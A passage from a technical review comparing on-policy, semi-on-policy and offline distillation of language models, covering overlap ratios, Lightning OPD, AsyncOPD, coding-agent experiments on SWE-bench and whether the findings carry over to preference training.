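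The initial student writes one response to each of about 14,000 problems, and the teacher scores them all. Training then uses the same loss as on-policy distillation. The responses and the teacher's probabilities stay fixed, but the software recomputes the student's probabilities at every step, so a token's score changes as the student learns. Both methods go through the problems in the same order, 128 at a time.

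Averaged over the whole training run, semi-on-policy distillation performed better for 14 of the 17 pairs. The table shows the gains for eight of them, in percentage points.

| Student | Teacher | Overlap ratio | Average gain | Gain at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-235B Instruct | 56.9% | +3.3 | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-30B Thinking | 58.9% | +7.6 | +9.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B Instruct | 62.5% | +7.1 | +9.5 |
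| Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-235B Thinking | 63.4% | +5.9 | +13.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 69.4% | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 79.7% | −1.4 | +1.4 |
| R1-Distill-7B | Polaris-7B | 86.8% | −0.7 | −2.6 |
| Nemotron-Cascade 2 | Its mathematics specialist | 89.3% | +0.1 | −0.1 |

Four of the 14 average gains were below one point, so semi-on-policy distillation clearly won for only ten pairs and roughly tied for most of the others.

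Zhao and colleagues report a gain of up to 13.6 points and a speedup of up to 11.4 times, but neither figure comes from a fully matched comparison. Both are for Qwen3-1.7B with the 4-billion-parameter teacher. The 13.6-point gain is the difference between the student's score of 39.8% after semi-on-policy distillation and the 26.2% reported for on-policy distillation in another paper. In their own matched runs, the final gain for this pair was 9.5 points, and the largest for any pair was 13.1. For the 11.4-times speedup, responses were limited to 4,000 tokens in semi-on-policy distillation and 16,000 in online distillation. When both limits were 16,000, the speedup was 7.6 times for the 14-billion-parameter student and 4.5 times for Nemotron-Cascade 2.

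### What the overlap ratio predicts

The overlap ratio tells developers how similar the two models are before training starts. At each position in the initial student's responses, take the student's $K$ most likely next tokens, $S_K$, and the teacher's, $T_K$:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|S_K \cap T_K|}{K}$$

Zhao and colleagues set $K$ to 64 and average over all positions. If 40 of the student's 64 tokens are also on the teacher's list, the overlap is 62.5%.

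Across the 17 pairs, the overlap ratio correlated at −0.73 with the average gain from semi-on-policy distillation. Fixed responses helped most when the two models were least alike. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the overlap first and using on-policy distillation only when the overlap is high.

A correlation of −0.73 accounts for about half the variation in the gains. The pairs also aren't independent, since seven of them use a version of Qwen3-1.7B as the student. Among the pairs with an overlap below 64%, the overlap barely predicts the size of the gain, and the pair with the lowest overlap gained less than half as much as some others.

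The overlap ratio also gives an unlikely token as much weight as a likely one. When He and colleagues distilled a coding agent, the two models' lists of 128 tokens overlapped by only 62.1%, even though the student's list held nearly all of the teacher's probability. The lists differed mainly in tokens that the teacher would almost never generate. A low overlap ratio can therefore make two models look more different than they are in practice.

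### Staying close to both models

Zhao and colleagues explain their results by arguing that good training responses must be close to what both the student and the teacher would write. Training on text like its own prepares the student for its mistakes, and the scores are more reliable when the text is also like the teacher's. On-policy distillation guarantees only that the student wrote the text. As training goes on, that text may move away from anything the teacher would write, which can't happen with fixed responses.

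Several of their experiments support this:

- **Who wrote the text.** Fixed responses from the teacher worked less well than fixed responses from the initial student, for both pairs tested. The advantage therefore doesn't come simply from using a fixed dataset.
- **Response length.** Allowing longer online responses hurt a pair with low overlap and helped one with higher overlap. Online responses also ended up 7% to 113% longer than the fixed ones for 15 of 16 pairs.
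- **The teacher's scores.** For 15 of 16 pairs, the teacher preferred a larger share of the tokens in the fixed responses, in the sense of giving them a higher probability than the student did.
- **Switching methods.** For pairs with low overlap, students that switched from fixed to fresh responses ended up at about the accuracy of students that had used fresh responses from the start, even if this meant losing earlier gains. For a pair with an overlap of 86.8%, switching improved the student and closed the gap with on-policy distillation.

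The switching experiment is the strongest of these because it shows that fresh responses harm a poorly matched student even when it starts from a better point. Shortening the fixed responses also made training worse, so their advantage isn't just that they are short.

Fine-tuning on the teacher's text complicates the explanation. It raised the overlap between Qwen3-1.7B and its 4-billion-parameter teacher only from 62.5% to 62.9%, but cut the average advantage of fixed responses from 7.1 points to 2.1. With a 4-billion-parameter student, the overlap rose from 62.5% to 63.1% and the advantage fell from 4.6 points to 1.5. Fine-tuning must have changed something important that the overlap ratio doesn't measure. The fine-tuned students also ended up performing worse than those trained with semi-on-policy distillation alone.

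Semi-on-policy distillation fails when the initial student is too weak. It did worse than on-policy distillation with a student that had only been pretrained, but better with an instruction-tuned student and the same teacher. Online training can replace a weak student's early responses with newer ones, whereas semi-on-policy training keeps using the same fixed set.

### Lightning OPD and the choice of teacher

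*Lightning OPD* (Wu, Han and Cai, 2026) deals with weak students by first fine-tuning the pretrained student on the teacher's solutions. The fine-tuned student then generates the responses for distillation. As in semi-on-policy distillation, the teacher scores these responses once.

They prove a limit on how far the offline update can differ from the online one. Write $\pi_0$ for the fine-tuned student that wrote the responses, and $g$ for each method's update:

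$$\|g_{\text{online}} - g_{\text{offline}}\| \le G\,\sigma_A\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \chi^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right] - 1$$

$G$ limits how strongly the student's parameters affect any one token, and $\sigma_A$ limits the total size of the scores in a response. The difference starts at zero, when the two students are the same, and can grow as the current student moves away from the other.

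The guarantee is much weaker for long responses. Suppose the initial student chose between two tokens with equal probability at every step, and training has shifted the probabilities to 55% and 45% at each step. For a single token, $\chi^2$ is 0.01. For 300 tokens it is about 19, and for 3,000 tokens about 9 trillion. The proof therefore can't explain why the method works on long mathematical solutions, though it is more relevant to short replies.

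Wu and colleagues also prove that the online and offline updates both stop if the student matches the teacher exactly. A small student usually can't do this.

In their experiments, Lightning OPD did about as well as the online version.

| | Mathematics | Code | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B student, fine-tuned only | 47.6% | 32.6% | |
| 4B student, online | 54.4% | 41.8% | 72 |
| 4B student, Lightning OPD | 55.4% | 41.5% | 20 |
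| 8B student, fine-tuned only | 50.8% | 40.8% | |
| 8B student, online | 55.6% | 44.2% | 120 |
| 8B student, Lightning OPD | 57.0% | 46.7% | 30 |

The GPU-hours in the table cover only the distillation stage. Both methods also need the fine-tuning stage, so the relative saving for the whole process is smaller than the table suggests.

The choice of teacher mattered more than the age of the responses. Wu and colleagues got the best results when the same teacher wrote the fine-tuning solutions and later scored the student. For the 8-billion-parameter student, switching to a different teacher for scoring lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 3.7 points with online distillation and by 6.8 points with Lightning OPD. The Lightning OPD student was then slightly less accurate than before distillation. Wu and colleagues note that Thinking Machines Lab's mathematics experiment also used different teachers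 for the solutions and the scoring.

*Lightning OPD 2.0* (2026) addresses the case where developers have to use two teachers. The teachers differ partly in wording, formatting and pace, and these differences recur across responses. The method estimates them from other saved responses and subtracts them from each token's score, which improved results on mathematics and code. Subtracting them could be risky for preference distillation, because tone and formatting may be part of what the student should learn.

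*Rethinking Offline On-Policy Distillation* (2026) still uses one teacher for both stages, but it compares the models on alternative tokens as well as the recorded ones. This gives the student more information from each saved response.

### How much staleness can distillation tolerate?

*AsyncOPD* (Kang, Galim and colleagues, 2026) varied the age of the responses from 0 to 128 batches while distilling a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 teacher into a pretrained 4-billion-parameter student. Training lasted 200 batches, with four updates per batch. In the run with the oldest responses, the initial student had written the responses in the first 128 batches, so this run was close to semi-on-policy distillation. The students were scored on correct answers to competition problems.

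The effect of older responses depended heavily on the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL gave the more accurate student when responses were fresh, but its accuracy fell faster as they aged, and forward KL eventually overtook it. Forward KL weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities, which stay fixed. Reverse KL uses the current student's probabilities, but the teacher has scored only tokens that an older student selected, so a token the current student has come to favor may have no teacher score.

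Reverse KL held up much better once the software recomputed each token's score. Suppose the old student gave a token a probability of 0.5, the teacher gives it 0.3, and the current student gives it 0.2. The old score is log(0.3/0.5), or −0.51, which pushes the token down even though the student already considers it less likely than the teacher does. The current score is log(0.3/0.2), or 0.41, which correctly pushes it up. Kang and colleagues combine the current score with an importance weight for the token:

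$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,q) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_{\text{old}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a\mid s)}\,\log\frac{q(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}\right]$$

As in DISCORD, each weight applies to only one token, so it can't correct for the text before that token, which still comes from the old student.

On one competition, accuracy fell by about 3.7 points for each doubling of staleness when the software kept the old scores and applied the weights without a limit. It fell by about 0.4 points when the software recomputed the scores. Two more elaborate methods from reinforcement learning did no better than recomputing the scores.

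Having the teacher score several randomly chosen next tokens at each position, instead of one, also helped. This takes little extra generation because the student doesn't continue the response from each token. Four tokens clearly improved training with very old responses, and 16 or 64 gave similar results. A fixed list of the old student's most likely tokens worked less well, because weighting can't make up for tokens missing from the list.

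Kang and colleagues then built a system that generates responses, scores them and trains the student at the same time. When the student's weights change, the system keeps unfinished responses and continues them with the new weights, so one response may contain text from several versions of the student. The system processed 1.6 to 3.8 times as many training tokens per second as one that ran the stages in turn, and final accuracy was similar. For example, a pretrained 4-billion-parameter student scored 25.0% on AIME 2024 with either system when the teacher scored 64 tokens at each position.

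### Coding agents with fixed and fresh attempts

He and colleagues' experiments on coding agents are a harder test of fixed responses, because a different early edit changes the files and test results that the agent sees later. An old attempt may soon have little to do with what the current student would encounter. The table shows the share of programming tasks that their students solved on three versions of SWE-bench.

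| Student and training | Verified | Pro | Multilingual | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9B, before distillation | 57.9% | 35.9% | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| 9B, online, sampled token | 61.3% | 38.7% | 43.1% | 47.7% |
| 9B, offline, sampled token | 63.7% | 36.5% | 46.0% | 48.7% |
| 9B, online, 128 tokens | 61.6% | 38.4% | 44.3% | 48.1% |
| 9B, offline, 128 tokens | 60.2% | 38.0% | 45.3% | 47.8% |
| 106B, before distillation | 59.9% | 35.8% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
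| 106B, online, sampled token | 60.4% | 37.1% | 45.0% | 47.5% |
| 106B, offline, sampled token | 60.4% | 37.5% | 44.6% | 47.5% |

Neither kind of training was consistently better. For the 106-billion-parameter student, the averages were identical.

As in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, whether the student or the teacher wrote the responses mattered more than when they were written. On another set of programming tasks, He and colleagues found that fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter student on the teacher's attempts lowered its scores by 1.4 to 3.1 points, while online distillation on its own attempts raised them by 2.0 to 3.8 points. They did not filter out the teacher's failed attempts, so a more selective dataset might have done better.

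### Do these results carry over to preferences?

Preference training with DPO benefited greatly from fresh responses, while distillation on mathematics and code often did as well without them. This difference is more likely to come from the kind of training signal than from preferences having no answer key. Lanchantin and colleagues' students also did 5 points worse on Math500 with offline DPO, even though software checked the answers.

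DPO trains the student only to widen the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and as we saw, this can make unseen responses more likely. In online training, the student would start writing those responses, and the judge could give them low scores. A teacher that scores every token gives the student target probabilities at each position. Once the student matches them throughout a response, training on that response again no longer changes the student. If this explanation is right, preference methods that match the teacher's token probabilities should need fresh responses less than those that use its rankings.

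Short responses should also make old data safer to use, because the student has fewer chances to depart from the saved text. But fixed data beat fresh data in mathematics largely because online responses grew long and hard for the teacher to score, and short responses mostly avoid that problem. In preference distillation, fixed responses may therefore save computation without making the student better.

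The lack of known right answers still matters for checking the results. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the model that ranked the online student's responses became less accurate as those responses moved away from its training data. Fresh responses show what the student has learned to write, but they may also be the ones the ranking model judges least accurately. Developers can measure the overlap ratio on any prompts without knowing the right answers, but the levels that separated good pairs from bad ones in mathematics may not be the same for dialogue.

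*On-Policy Distillation Meets Off-Policy GRPO* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. It trains small search models to rank documents according to a user's instructions, using a larger teacher model's rankings as the signal. One student learned from a fixed set of teacher rankings, and another wrote its own rankings for the teacher to evaluate. They essentially tied, at 0.7608 and 0.7624, on a measure of how highly they ranked the best documents. The student that learned from its own rankings did better on a benchmark unlike the training data. Fresh responses might therefore matter most on unfamiliar prompts, and a test similar to the training data would not show that benefit. But the students differed in who wrote their rankings as well as in how fresh the rankings were, and ranking documents is much simpler than writing a reply.

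ADPA did well on preference tests of written replies after training on a single round of student responses. Gao and colleagues didn't run a comparison that changed only whether those responses were refreshed, so their results don't show whether a second round would have helped. Testing this would require training the same student with the same preference-tuned teacher and prompts at several refresh intervals, then having human raters or a judge unrelated to the teacher evaluate the replies.
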